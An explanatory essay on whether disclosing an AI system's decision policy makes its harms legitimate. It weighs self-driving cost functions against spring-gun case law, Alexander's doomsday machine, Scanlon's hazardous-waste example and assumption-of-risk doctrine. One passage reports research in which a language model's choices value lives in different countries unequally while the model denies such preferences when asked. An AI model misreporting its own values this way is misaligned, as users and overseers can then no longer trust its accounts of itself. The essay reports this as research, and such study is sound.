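# Can disclosing an AI system's decision policy make its harms legitimate?

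## What the claim says

The claim is that if the makers of an AI system publish beforehand how it trades off lives or interests, the harms it then causes are legitimate. AI systems increasingly make choices that help some people and harm others, and some of those harms are foreseeable. A self-driving car that edges away from a truck in the next lane moves closer to the cyclist on its other side. Software that ranks patients for a donated kidney puts one person ahead of another. A system's decision policy is the rule it uses to make such choices, whether somebody wrote the rule down or the system learned it in training.

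The claim is appealing because of a difference between machines and human drivers. A driver who swerves in a panic has decided nothing in advance and so has nothing to disclose. Kauppinen points out in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that designers of self-driving vehicles can build in principles for distributing risk before anyone crashes, whereas ethics could once only assess decisions made in the heat of the moment. New America's *The Moral Gray Space of AI Decisions* (2018) likens a self-driving car's swerve into another car, scripted or learned, to premeditated injury, which law and ethics treat much more harshly than an accident. But a company can also announce its policy in advance, and announcing a danger does seem to change something. A homeowner who puts up a sign about the dog is in a better position than one who doesn't. How much disclosure improves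 the maker's position depends on what it discloses, who hears of it, and what "legitimate" means.

### Rules, weights and learned tendencies

A decision policy can be a written rule. Since 2021, German law has required a driverless car's accident-avoidance system to put human life above every other interest and, where harm to life is unavoidable, to ignore personal characteristics. A 2022 decree adds that the car may not prioritize protecting its occupants over protecting people outside it. Anyone can read and dispute these rules, but they leave many questions open, including whether the car should hit one person to avoid hitting five.

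In most self-driving software the policy sits in a cost function, a formula that gives every available manoeuvre a number so that the software can pick the lowest. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one with the ethics in plain view. Their planner generates many possible paths. For each path and each road user it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected injury, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calls the product that person's risk. It then combines the risks:

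$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

Here J_B is the average risk across all road users, J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of users, and J_M is a measure of the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. Each person gets a responsibility score between 0 and just under 1, and a score of 0.5 removes half of a pedestrian's risk from the sum. The w terms are the weights.

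Geisslinger and colleagues released their code as open-source software, which is close to full disclosure. A reader who knew the principles but not the weights would know little about how the system distributes risk. A large w_B favours paths that lower the total risk, even if it is concentrated on one cyclist, while a large w_E favours paths that spread the risk evenly, even if the total rises. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of conflicting goals in self-driving vehicles, warns that when policy choices are buried in low-level technical detail, manufacturers and their engineers make them without public deliberation. Publishing the code does not by itself solve this problem, since most of the public cannot read it.

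Matters are worse where the policy is a tendency that a system picked up in training and that nobody wrote. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to recover such tendencies from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The method offers a model many choices between outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives in a given country, and fits a curve to the answers:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$$

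Setting the curves for two countries equal gives an exchange rate, which is the number of lives in one country that the model's choices treat as equivalent to a given number in the other. In the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, lives in the United States counted for much less than lives in China, and lives in China counted for less than lives in Pakistan. If asked directly, the same model may deny preferring one country's population to another's. A company that published its model's own account of its preferences could therefore publish something false in good faith.

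Careful measurement may not produce a single figure to publish either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five language models pairwise choices, first without context and then as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but their exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A rate of ten to one in one setting might be about twenty-five to one, or four to one, in another. An honest disclosure would have to list rates by setting, and it would cover only the settings that somebody had tested.

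### Who hears of the policy, and when

Disclosure means making the policy available, which a maker can do by telling the user or by publishing it to everyone. An essay in Zócalo Public Square considers telling the user through a plain-language description in the owner's manual or an agreement that drivers must accept before the first trip. It concedes that most people would scroll to the end and click. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon opens his essay *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* by imagining someone with a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms there is no time to read.

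Even if a user reads the whole policy, other people are also at risk. A car that gives trucks a wider berth shifts some danger onto whoever is on the other side, and, as New America notes, it does so without their consent or even their awareness. These third parties neither use the system nor have any agreement with its maker. Publishing the policy makes it available to them, but it may not reach them. Lawyers use the word "notice" for a person's actual awareness of a danger, or for a warning adequate to create that awareness. Voorhoeve, discussing an example of Scanlon's about the removal of hazardous material, imagines a warning campaign so vivid that everyone it reaches will stay away. The vivid leaflets cost more, so they reach slightly fewer people. Although the officials disclose the danger as widely as their means allow, they can predict that one person will have no notice of it and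 will take his usual walk on the day of the excavation.

The timing of disclosure also matters. In the United States, companies that run automated vehicles report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, after they happen. These reports are a limited form of disclosure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares these crashes with those of human drivers, treats phrases like "both vehicles sustained damage" as boilerplate that establishes only that contact occurred. It also gives little weight to whether a vehicle was towed, since fleet operators may collect a car simply because company policy forbids it to resume the trip. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) argues that reports should also include how the vehicle's decision process may have contributed to the crash.

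Even the best report on a harm comes too late for the person harmed to use it to avoid or accept the risk. Other people can use it to check whether the cars follow the published policy. The claim about legitimacy therefore requires disclosing the policy in advance, then using later reports to check that the disclosure was accurate.

### What "legitimate" can mean

Someone who calls a harm legitimate may have any of four things in mind:

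- The act that caused the harm was permissible.
- Nobody wronged the victim, who therefore has no complaint.
- The maker owes no compensation.
- The public accepts the harm, or the system that caused it.

A harm can be legitimate in the sense that the act was permissible and still fail the test of compensation, as German traffic law shows. Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis that comply with every rule, and one of them injures a cyclist in a manoeuvre that any reasonable person would approve. Even if the company acted permissibly, section 7 of the German *Road Traffic Act* (2021) requires the vehicle's holder to compensate the cyclist, because the duty arises from the operation of the vehicle and does not depend on fault. Force majeure excludes this duty and the cyclist's own fault can reduce it, but prior publication of how the car decides is not among the exclusions. Section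 8a also bars a commercial carrier from excluding or limiting its liability for the death or injury of paying passengers, so a clause in the taxi app would not help the company.

The duty to pay does not settle the harder question of whether anybody wronged the cyclist. Legislators may impose such a duty because the victim had a right that the car infringed. They may also impose it because they think whoever profits from a dangerous machine should bear its costs, which does not imply that the holder did anything wrong.

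Public acceptance differs in kind from the other three. Political philosophers distinguish normative legitimacy, which means having the right to exercise power over others, from perceived legitimacy, which means being believed to have that right. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply this distinction to automated decisions in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, noting that Enron and Volkswagen had good reputations until their misconduct came out. A survey showing that people are content with a published policy is evidence about perceived legitimacy. It may also bear on normative legitimacy, since people often have good reasons for what they accept, but it cannot substitute for normative legitimacy.

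Normative legitimacy also raises the question of who was entitled to choose the policy, which the verdict on a single crash leaves out. A company might pick sensible weights and still not have been entitled to pick them for a whole city.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in premises, the case for the claim runs as follows:

1. The maker published the system's decision policy before the system harmed anyone.
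2. The people at risk could have learned of the policy.
3. They went on exposing themselves to the system.
4. Whoever goes on exposing himself to a risk he could have learned of accepts the result.
5. So the harm is legitimate.

In premise 1, publication has to serve either as a warning or as a way to submit the policy to public judgement. Premise 2 is only that people *could* have learned of the policy, so it relies on public notice, the idea that making something available to everyone counts as telling each person.

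Premise 3 is a form of assumption of risk, a defence in injury law that defeats or reduces a claim because the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. The premise is harder to apply to third parties. Someone who crosses the street on the way to work "goes on exposing himself" to self-driving cars mainly by leaving home.

Under premise 4, exposure counts as consent, a voluntary and informed act by which a person permits what would otherwise wrong them. Medicine has the most developed rules for this kind of consent. Pedestrians don't sign anything, so their consent would have to be tacit, given by silence or conduct.

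A defender who gives up premises 3 and 4 can reach the conclusion by two other routes, neither of which requires individuals to accept the policy. One is hypothetical consent. If the policy lowers everyone's risk, then everyone would have had reason to agree to it, although nobody asked them. The other is public authorisation, in which a body entitled to decide for the people affected examines the policy and approves it. Publication matters less on both routes. On the first, it only provides evidence of the benefit, which would exist even if the policy were secret. On the second, the policy must be open to view, but the approval would make the harms legitimate.

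### Who defends it

Nobody seems to defend the claim for every system and every victim. The closest arguments come from the philosophy of punishment and self-defence. In *The Doomsday Machine*, the legal philosopher Larry Alexander (1980) imagined an automatic device that kills anyone who knowingly commits a crime, however petty, after the authorities have told the entire population about the device. He argued that it is permissible for such a device to inflict harm far out of proportion to the offence, provided that people have adequate notice of the threat and the person who triggers it acts wrongfully. He also thought it wrong almost by definition to threaten people in order to deter what they have a right to do. People have a right to cycle to work, so his defence does not extend to the victims who matter most here.

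The claim also resembles the consensual theory of punishment proposed by the Argentine philosopher Carlos Nino. On this theory, a person who knowingly commits a crime tacitly consents to the legal penalty, an argument with nearly the same structure as premises 1 to 4. Alexander (1986), in *Consent, punishment, and proportionality*, objected that if consent is all that matters, any penalty becomes legitimate once the offender goes ahead with knowledge of the law. Nino (1986), in *Does Consent Override Proportionality?*, answered in part by looking at causation. A defender who wounds an attacker with a knife performs the last voluntary act before the injury, whereas an attacker who sets off a device that someone else installed performs that act himself. The AI version goes further than either writer allowed, because it requires only the opportunity to know, rather than actual knowledge, and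 does not require a crime.

In *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, Farrell relies on prior threats to defend harming people for the sake of deterrence, but admits that it is not at all obvious how the warning helps.

Writers on self-driving cars mostly call for openness without claiming that it excuses harm. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) wants engineers to involve the wider community so that the values in a cost function are set "correctly or at least transparently", which allows that a transparent policy could still be wrong. The essay in Zócalo Public Square says consumers have a right to know how their cars will choose, but leaves open how buying a car with that knowledge would affect their responsibility for a crash.

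### An invented town

In an invented town, 700,000 people travel only by car and 300,000 travel only on foot or by bicycle. A company wants to replace the town's human drivers with self-driving cars and has published decision policy P. It could have chosen policy Q.

| Deaths per year | Car occupants (700,000) | People on foot or bicycle (300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 70 | 30 |
| Published policy P | 20 | 40 |
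| Policy Q | 45 | 25 |

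## Warnings and automatic devices

Under policy P, the company's cars kill forty pedestrians and cyclists a year in the invented town, ten more than human drivers used to kill. Suppose the company tells the bereaved families that it had put up posters of the policy on every bus shelter in town for months beforehand, so the victims knew what the cars would do and went out anyway. This defence relies only on the warning and doesn't require a consent form, a vote or a claim that the policy was good for the people it killed.

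English judges once accepted this kind of defence in a case about another machine that people set up in advance and left to act by itself.

### Spring guns

A spring gun is a firearm, often a shotgun, rigged to fire when someone trips over a wire attached to it. Landowners in early nineteenth-century England hid them in woods to keep out poachers. In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man gathering nuts in a wood with nine or ten spring guns stepped on a wire and was severely wounded. He had known the guns were there, and he lost his suit against the owner.

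The judges admitted that the owner could not lawfully have shot the man in person. In *Johnson v. Patterson*, a Connecticut judgment of 1840, Sherman explains how they got past this difficulty. Mr Justice Best held that owners may use whatever force is absolutely necessary to keep people off their land, and that an absent owner needs harsher means than one who is present. Mr Justice Holroyd relied on the warning. He reasoned that a person who has express notice of the guns and wrongfully walks in is the one who fires the gun, not whoever set it. On his account, the owner needs no excuse because he did not shoot the nut-gatherer.

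*Bird v Holbrook* (1828) had the opposite outcome. A tulip grower who had lost £20 worth of plants to thieves set a spring gun in his walled garden. In 1825 a man who knew nothing about the gun set it off when he went in to fetch a stray peafowl. He won his case because he had had no notice. One of the judges, Burrough, also gave a broader reason: "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Taken literally, that rule means *Ilott* was wrongly decided, since a landowner may not shoot a nut-gatherer in person, however clearly he has warned him.

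The Iowa judges in *Hooker v. Miller* (1873) compared the two English cases, which together allowed a trespasser to recover damages unless he had notice. They added that New York courts had also required the property to be valuable enough to justify a device that could kill.

*The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices* (Bohlen and Burns, 1926) explains why notice matters so much by comparing the device with a human guard. A guard can tell a lawful visitor from an intruder, order the intruder to leave, and use no more force than the situation needs. A gun fired by a tripwire can do none of this. A notice posted in advance partly replaces the guard's order to leave, and it keeps most people out. It is also evidence that the owner wants intruders to stay away, whereas hiding the device would suggest a wish to hurt them.

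On this basis Bohlen and Burns accept barbed wire and broken glass on walls, even against harmless trespassers against whom a guard could lawfully have used almost no force. Where such fences are common, they don't require a sign, because a trespasser at night knows to expect them. But the injuries in these cases are slight, and Bohlen and Burns think it clear that no interest merely in property can equal the interest in life and limb. So a warning can excuse an owner for somewhat more harm than a guard could lawfully do, but on their view it does not excuse killing a harmless trespasser.

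### The ban

Lord Suffield brought a bill against spring guns before the House of Lords in 1825. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he knew that landowners put up notices but thought little of them. Travellers could not read the notices at night. People also had innocent reasons for crossing hedges. One rider's hat nearly blew into a wood during a snowstorm, and he noticed a board announcing guns and man-traps as he reached up to save it. Some owners put up boards without setting guns, so people were unsure which boards to believe. Suffield had recently seen one that read "Spring-guns set here. N. B. This is no joke." He added that a man with his finger on the trigger might still decide not to shoot, while a spring gun fired automatically.

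The Commons debated a ban two years later, and the guns' defenders had a serious case. According to Hansard, Sir John Shelley argued that terror of the guns prevented a great deal of crime, which was better than punishing it. Lord Blandford predicted that without them armed keepers would have to fight poachers at night, with far more bloodshed. Others said they had seen their keepers come home badly wounded. Hansard also records Lord Wharncliffe telling the Lords that one of his keepers had been murdered before he used spring guns, and that he had had no fights since. On this view, if the warning works, the gun hardly ever fires and everyone is safer.

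Shelley then admitted to the House that he had never set a gun himself and had only put up a board saying he had. His board is the best example in favor of warnings, because it deterred people without any risk of shooting them.

The real guns shot people, mostly innocent ones. Charles Tennyson, who moved the bill, said that everyone he had heard of being killed or mutilated since the last debate was innocent. Suffield told the Lords of a gamekeeper killed or wounded by his own gun within the past fortnight, and of a boy who went into a wood at midday to drive out some sheep. Robert Peel, then Home Secretary, feared that the ban would increase crime but voted for it because the guns seldom or never hit the guilty. Charles Barclay, who used them on his own land, described how his under-keeper, who knew all about the guns, forgot them and chased a woodcock into a wire. The man lay on the ground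 waiting to die until he realized that he wasn't hurt, because Barclay had quietly taken the shot out.

Bad luck only partly explains this pattern of victims. Someone who makes a living from a wood has good reason to read the boards and find out where the wires run. The better a warning works on the people it is aimed at, the larger the share of remaining victims who never saw it, forgot it, or had a good reason to be there. The number of people a warning has kept safe is therefore poor evidence of what it did for the people who got hurt.

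Sir Edmund Carrington argued that nobody would tolerate a landowner who put up a notice saying that his keepers had orders to fire on trespassers. He could not see why the owner should be allowed to "make chance his proxy" and do the same thing by machine. The Commons voted 104 to 42 to proceed, and the ban became law that year.

Section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, set out in the Court of Appeal's *R v Cockburn* (2008) and still in force, makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or similar engine with intent to kill or gravely injure "a trespasser or other person". It has exceptions for vermin traps and for devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, but none for an owner who put up a warning sign. Cockburn had hung a steel plate, fitted with about twenty nails, each four inches long, so that it would swing down at whoever opened his shed door.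 It hit an army officer, who had put an arm across his face, and the court upheld Cockburn's conviction.

### What the warning contributes

Legislators can ban a device because it causes too many accidents without rejecting Holroyd's reasoning. Sherman attacked that reasoning in the Connecticut case, where a landowner had told his neighbour that he would put out poison for the neighbour's trespassing chickens, and then did so. Sherman held that the warning was sufficient but that the landowner was still liable.

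Sherman asked what each party to a spring-gun shooting intends. The trespasser intends to trespass but hopes to avoid the wire, while the owner intends the gun to fire if anyone treads there. Knowing about a danger does not make the trespasser the person who causes it. Sherman then imagined an owner who announces that he will be in his field at a certain hour with a loaded gun, and who shoots the first person to come in. Everyone agreed that this was unlawful, although the victim had as much warning as the nut-gatherer did.

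His next example bears directly on self-driving cars. An owner sets a spring gun in a field that his neighbour has a right to cross. The neighbour knows about the gun, crosses anyway and is wounded. English lawyers conceded that the owner would be liable. But the neighbour had the same notice as a trespasser and trod on the same kind of wire, so if notice makes the shooting the trespasser's own act, it must make it the neighbour's own act too. The difference between them is that the trespasser was in the wrong. Anyone defending the gun on that basis would have to argue that trespassing is bad enough to deserve being shot, which nobody was willing to do.

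Sherman thought a further consequence of Holroyd's argument refuted it. If people bring on themselves whatever follows from a choice they made with full knowledge, the state could punish every offence with death, since any offender could have avoided the penalty by obeying the law.

### Alexander's satellite

A hundred and forty years later, Larry Alexander argued for something very close to that consequence. The automatic device in *The Doomsday Machine* is a satellite that reads the mind of anyone who commits a crime. The authorities have told everyone about it, and the society that built it criminalizes only acts that clearly violate someone's moral rights. The satellitei­mmediately destroys the offender with a ray if he knew the act was a crime, had no excuse or justification, had the capacity to commit a crime, and was not acting under duress or in the heat of passion. Even deliberate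 overparking triggers the ray, and nobody can call it back.

Most people think that hanging pickpockets was excessive, and the satellite looks worse. Alexander challenges this intuition with smaller cases. A burglar phones to say that he will search your house tonight and has a weak heart, and asks you to leave your valuables in plain sight. You hide them on the top shelf of a closet and come home to find him dead. Someone who can't swim writes to say that he will cross your moat while you are away. Few people think you have to drain it. In each case, someone intent on violating your rights knows that the attempt may kill him and goes ahead anyway. Alexander says the satellite case has the same structure.

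He then removes the differences between the satellite and a hanging judge one at a time:

- The satellite never misses, but it could catch only one crime in three.
- It strikes immediately, but it could wait a year.
- A moat stops the thief before he gets the jewels, whereas the ray comes too late to prevent the crime. But then consider a diamond with a bomb inside it and a notice saying so. The explosion destroys the diamond along with the thief, so it doesn't save the owner's property either.

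The people Alexander polled informally did not think that changing the odds or the timing mattered. The remaining difference is that a judge can still show mercy after the crime and the satellite can't. Alexander leaves open whether this is important, but remarks that if it is, it gives us a reason to build the machine.

Alexander's two conditions are that the person acts wrongfully (the wrongful act principle) and has had adequate notice (the notice principle). If both hold, he allows more harm than is needed to prevent the act. In his example, five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn. The sheriff could carry them off one by one, at great effort, or hire deputies and drain the town's budget. Instead he puts a machine gun on the roof, tells the sunbathers that it will start firing in five minutes, and leaves. Alexander thinks this is permissible. He then suggests that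 if the sheriff may set the gun on a timer, he may conceivably fire it himself, and that the council could then make death the penalty for sitting on the lawn. Sherman had also seen no difference between the gun on a wire and the gun in the owner's hands, but concluded that both were forbidden.

Many readers will think the lawn example refutes the theory that permits it. Alexander accepts it because he thinks respecting adults includes letting them gamble away what they would otherwise deserve to keep. The threat makes crime a bad gamble, but a fair one because the person was given notice. Alexander raises but does not solve the problem of how much the gambler has to know. Must he know the exact penalty, or only that there is one? What if he underestimates the odds, or hears the warning and doesn't believe it?

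The philosopher Alan Goldman had already objected that a warning does not make an injustice just. If I warn you that I will assault you whenever you say something I believe to be false, you can avoid the assault by keeping quiet, but I would still be wrong to hit you. Alexander replies that the example does not meet his first condition, because speaking is not a wrong. This answers the objection to his theory, but it also means that a warning is not enough by itself.

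In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn justified the threat of punishment before the punishment itself. Most theories justify punishment first and treat the threat as an announcement of it. Quinn imagined machines that punish wrongdoers without any further human decision, and argued that people may set them up to protect themselves. If creating the threat was permissible, he held, carrying it out by machine needs no separate justification. He based the right to threaten on the right to protect oneself against wrongdoers. A car company has no such right against pedestrians, who are not attacking it.

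### Nino on causes and public machines

Holroyd's idea that the victim performed the act himself also appears in Nino, who attributes an injury to whoever performed the last voluntary act before it. He borrows this criterion from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. By this test, the burglar with the weak heart causes his own death, as does a thief who falls while climbing to a ninth-floor balcony to steal a flowerpot. Ordinary punishment is different because judges and prison wardens act after the criminal does, so they cause the harm and have to justify it by the greater harm it prevents.

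By this distinction, the satellite case is like the burglar's, since nobody acts after the offender. Nino therefore needs another objection to the satellite, and his is that it belongs to the state. Someone who hides his own jewels need not weigh the danger to thieves, but the state may create a device only if it does more good than harm, counting the harms that people bring on themselves with it. Killing everyone who overparks would presumably fail this test. Consent limits how the state may pursue the goal of doing more good than harm, but it cannot replace that goal, because it would be pointless to set up penalties merely so that people could consent to them.

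Nino leaves private devices like the jewel owner's alone because the person harmed had no right to do what he did, took the risk for his own benefit, and involved nobody else's interests. If the person harmed was in the right, a car company can't defend its device on the ground that it is private.

### The hazardous waste

Spring guns and satellites are built to hurt people. A car company could fairly object to the comparison, since it would be happy if its cars never hit anyone, and its policy only determines who bears the remaining risk. Scanlon's example in *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Oxford lectures, fits the company's position better.

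Town officials have to dig up hazardous waste near a residential area and move it to keep it from seeping into the water supply. Enough chemicals will escape to damage the lungs of sensitive people who are outdoors nearby. The officials fence both sites, wet the material down, use covered trucks, work when few people are about, and warn everyone to stay inside. Two people still get hurt. One never heard about the danger, despite the mailings and sound trucks, and went for his usual walk. The other heard about it, became curious, sneaked past the guards and climbed the fence to watch.

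Scanlon uses the name "Forfeiture View" for the natural idea that the woman who climbed the fence gave up her right to complain by choosing to go in. The same idea underlies the modern legal defence of assumption of risk. He grants that forfeiture has little to do with foolishness. Someone might weigh the danger carefully and decide, given her age and health, that a day's work on an outdoor project she loved was worth the risk. She would be as responsible for the result as the woman who climbed the fence.

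Scanlon nevertheless rejects the view. He judges policies by whether anyone affected could reasonably reject them, and he thinks the warning matters because it gives people a valuable chance to avoid harm. It is a protective measure, like the fences and the covered trucks. The woman's complaint is weaker because the officials gave her a good chance to avoid harm, and her decision to waste it does not weaken the complaint further. A man who hears the warning and then forgets it is in the same situation, although he never chose to take a risk. Barclay's under-keeper would have been another example if the gun had been loaded with shot. Even the walker whom the warning did not reach may have no valid complaint, if the officials could not have made his injury less likely without inordinate expense. But unlike the other two, he knew nothing that would have allowed him to protect himself.

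Scanlon also explains why a person's choice looks so decisive. The choice comes last, when the safe site, the fences and the careful digging are already in place and attract no attention. The victim's decision therefore seems to settle the matter alone, although it settles the matter only because those precautions were taken. Similarly, "they knew" sounds like a complete answer when the speaker has assumed, without saying so, that a published policy was reasonable and the danger easy to avoid.

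In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, Voorhoeve finds a gap in this account. He supposes that the standard warning itself arouses the woman's curiosity, so she would have been safer if nobody had warned her. He calls her Curious and the uninformed man Walker, and has the officials choose between policies that would each harm one of them. The third policy becomes available when the second is no longer available.

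| Policy | Walker | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a plain warning that reaches all | Warned, stays in, healthy | Warned, goes to look, severe lung disease |
| Vivid Warning: frightening leaflets that miss one person | Unaware, severe lung disease | Warned, stays in, healthy |
| Low Emissions: a cover over the site, with a warning that misses one person | Unaware, a week's cough | Warned, stays in, healthy |

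Most people would choose Inform Everyone over Vivid Warning, because Curious could have stayed at home and Walker had no reason to stay there. Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon can't explain this preference. If a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, then it was worth nothing to Curious, whom it lured. Scanlon answers that warnings benefit people in general. Voorhoeve replies that officials can often predict how a population will respond to a particular leaflet, and should not ignore what they know about those who will respond badly.

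The Forfeiture View gets the first comparison right but the next one wrong. It ranks Inform Everyone above Low Emissions, because Curious would have no complaint about her ruined lungs while Walker could complain about his cough. Voorhoeve thinks it obvious that the officials should cover the site. He proposes judging the situation of people who can make an informed choice by their opportunities, which count for less if they are strongly disposed to choose badly, and judging everyone else's situation by what happens to them. This puts Inform Everyone above Vivid Warning, because being able to avoid lung disease is better than simply getting it, and Low Emissions above Inform Everyone, because a cough is better than being strongly tempted into lung disease. Even an excellent warning may therefore not justify leaving a danger as it is when it could be reduced.

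### Crossing the road

Alexander's argument does not cover a person who crosses the street at a green light or cycles to work. In a note to *The Doomsday Machine*, he says that one of the most difficult questions in social philosophy is what risks, including the risk of accidents, we may fairly impose on morally innocent people. The pedestrian is in the same position as Sherman's neighbour, who knew about the gun and had a right to cross the field.

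Appealing to causation does not help the company either. When a driverless car hits a pedestrian, the last voluntary act before the collision may well be the pedestrian's step off the kerb. If the criterion that Nino borrows were applied mechanically, it would imply that pedestrians hit by such cars at crossings caused the collisions themselves.

Jaywalkers are a harder case because they do break a rule. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built gives less weight to the risk to a pedestrian who is responsible for the danger, and a company that published this policy could claim to meet both of Alexander's conditions. But Alexander stipulates that his devices pose no threat to anyone who acts in ignorance, by mistake or with an excuse, and his satellite can read minds. A car's cameras may show a man stepping out between parked vehicles without showing whether he is taking a short cut,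 has just arrived from another country, or is running after a toddler. Bohlen and Burns made the same objection to spring guns. Even a jaywalker who knew the policy and had no excuse has committed only a minor offence.

A warning could matter more in a different setting. Suppose the company tests its cars at high speed on a closed road one Sunday. It fences the road, tells the whole town, keeps another route open, and has good reason to run the test. Somebody climbs the fence to film the cars, and one hits him. He has little to complain about, for the reasons Scanlon gives. The danger was brief, confined to one place, and very easy to avoid, and the company had done what it reasonably could to keep people safe.

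The town's ordinary streets are a very different case. On an honest poster, people on foot or bicycle would read that their yearly chance of being killed had risen from one in 10,000 to one in 7,500. To avoid that risk they would have to stay off the streets for good, which is much more to ask than staying indoors for a day. More specific information would be more useful. A cyclist who learns that the cars drift towards the bicycle lane when they pass a truck can hang back, which is a good reason to publish such details. But publishing can also backfire, since some teenagers who learn that the cars always brake for people might be tempted to step out in front of them, as Curious was by the plain warning. Small children and visitors won't know what has been published in any case.

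The company could have chosen policy Q, under which fifteen fewer pedestrians and cyclists would die each year than under P. In the waste example, the officials could say they had already kept the dust down as far as they reasonably could. To make a similar claim, the company would have to explain why it did not choose Q. It may have a good answer, because sixty people a year die in total under P and seventy under Q. But that answer is based on the number of deaths and would be just as strong if the company had never put up a poster.

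## Accepting a risk in injury law

The posters in the invented town prove that the company offered a warning, but not that any particular victim saw it, understood it or agreed to anything. Defendants who plead assumption of risk in injury cases try to prove those further facts. The defence's Latin motto, *volenti non fit injuria*, means that a willing person suffers no legal wrong. Where the defence succeeds completely, the injured person gets nothing, even from a careless defendant. It is the doctrine in injury law closest to premise 4 of the argument, that exposure to a risk counts as accepting the result.

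The defence matters more for AI than it would in a heavily regulated industry. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the common law of torts (judge-made injury law) to largely govern advanced AI development until legislators do more.

### What the defendant has to prove

The law professor Amy Stein, in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives the elements of the defence in American law:

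1. The injured person knew the facts that made the situation dangerous.
2. He knew that it was dangerous.
3. He appreciated the nature and extent of the danger.
4. He exposed himself to it voluntarily.

The defendant must prove all four. Most courts apply a subjective test to the first three, so the defendant has to show that this plaintiff, given his age and experience, understood the danger, not just that a sensible person would have.

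Stein illustrates the test with accidents from the early years of electricity. A carpenter who died of an electric shock had not assumed the risk, because he wasn't an electrician and didn't know the work was unsafe, but a man with more than a decade of experience with electric wires had assumed it. A general sense of danger is not enough. One court held that an experienced mechanic had not accepted the risk of a flame caused by drilling just because he knew that welding is risky.

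A plaintiff does not need to understand how the machine works, however. Most people who ride in trains and planes couldn't explain how they work, and Stein distinguishes being able to explain a technology from knowing its risks. This distinction affects what a company should disclose. A cyclist who knew only how often the cars hit cyclists would be closer to meeting the third element than one who had studied every weight in the cost function, because the weights don't show the accident rate.

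The fourth element is easiest to prove for recreation, which courts almost always treat as voluntary. The Supreme Court of California has described recreation as "voluntary in a manner employment and daily transportation are not", a distinction that makes the element harder to prove for a company whose product is daily transportation. Courts have also refused to count a moment's inattention as a choice, as when someone's hand strays into a meat slicer.

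### Knowing about a risk and agreeing to bear it

A person can knowingly face a danger without agreeing to bear the loss if they are hurt. The House of Lords relied on this distinction in *Smith v Baker* (1891). Smith drilled rock for railway contractors while a crane swung stones over his head, often without warning. He knew this was dangerous and had complained about it before a stone fell and injured him. His employers argued that he had accepted the risk by staying in the job, but most of the judges disagreed. Smith had agreed to drill rock, and knowing that his employers ran the crane carelessly did not mean he had permitted it.

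Lord Bramwell dissented. He thought that Smith had considered the pay worth the danger and had not bargained for compensation on top of it. This is a serious argument, since people do take dangerous jobs for the money, and an employer who pays extra for danger has arguably bought the worker's consent to it. But it assumes that the wage reflected the risk from the crane and that Smith could realistically have refused.

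The Lords did find that a claimant had accepted the risk in *ICI v Shatwell* (1965). George and James Shatwell were brothers and experienced shotfirers, the workers who set off explosives in a quarry. They needed to test a circuit of detonators, but their wire was too short to reach the shelter. While a colleague was fetching a longer one, the brothers tested the circuit in the open, which both their employer and the safety regulations forbade, and the explosion injured them both. George sued the company, arguing that it was responsible for James's negligence. He lost because he had understood the danger and had freely chosen to run it with his brother rather than wait for the longer wire.

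Most users of a self-driving car are more like Smith than like George Shatwell. Even a commuter who has read the policy and rides every day has usually agreed only to be driven to work, not to excuse the company if it chose the policy carelessly. A user more plausibly accepts the risk if he sees a cautious setting and a fast setting side by side, with the accident rate of each, and picks the fast one, because he has a safe alternative, as George did. He can accept the danger only for himself, not for the cyclist he passes.

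### Signed waivers and implied acceptance

Acceptance is express when the plaintiff explicitly agrees to bear the risk, typically by signing a waiver before skiing or bungee jumping. By Stein's count, at least forty-six American states allowed such waivers in January 2022. Courts nevertheless refuse to enforce waivers against employees, who may have little bargaining power, or in favour of common carriers and utilities, which owe duties to the public. They also often refuse when the defendant was grossly negligent, and they are wary of waivers for medical care.

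Acceptance is implied when a court infers it from conduct. American lawyers divide implied acceptance into two kinds. Primary assumption of risk covers dangers inherent in an activity, such as a hard tackle in football, where the other player has not been negligent. Secondary assumption of risk covers dangers that the defendant negligently created and the plaintiff knowingly faced. The company in the invented town would need the secondary form if its choice of policy was careless, because only that form excuses a defendant who was at fault.

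Most American courts no longer treat the secondary form as a complete defence. They once denied all compensation to a plaintiff whose carelessness had contributed to the injury, so it made little practical difference whether they said he had been careless or had accepted the risk. During the twentieth century most states replaced that rule with comparative fault, under which a jury divides responsibility and reduces the award by the plaintiff's share. If his losses are $1 million and he was 20 per cent at fault, he gets $800,000. A Florida jury divided responsibility between Tesla and a driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025).

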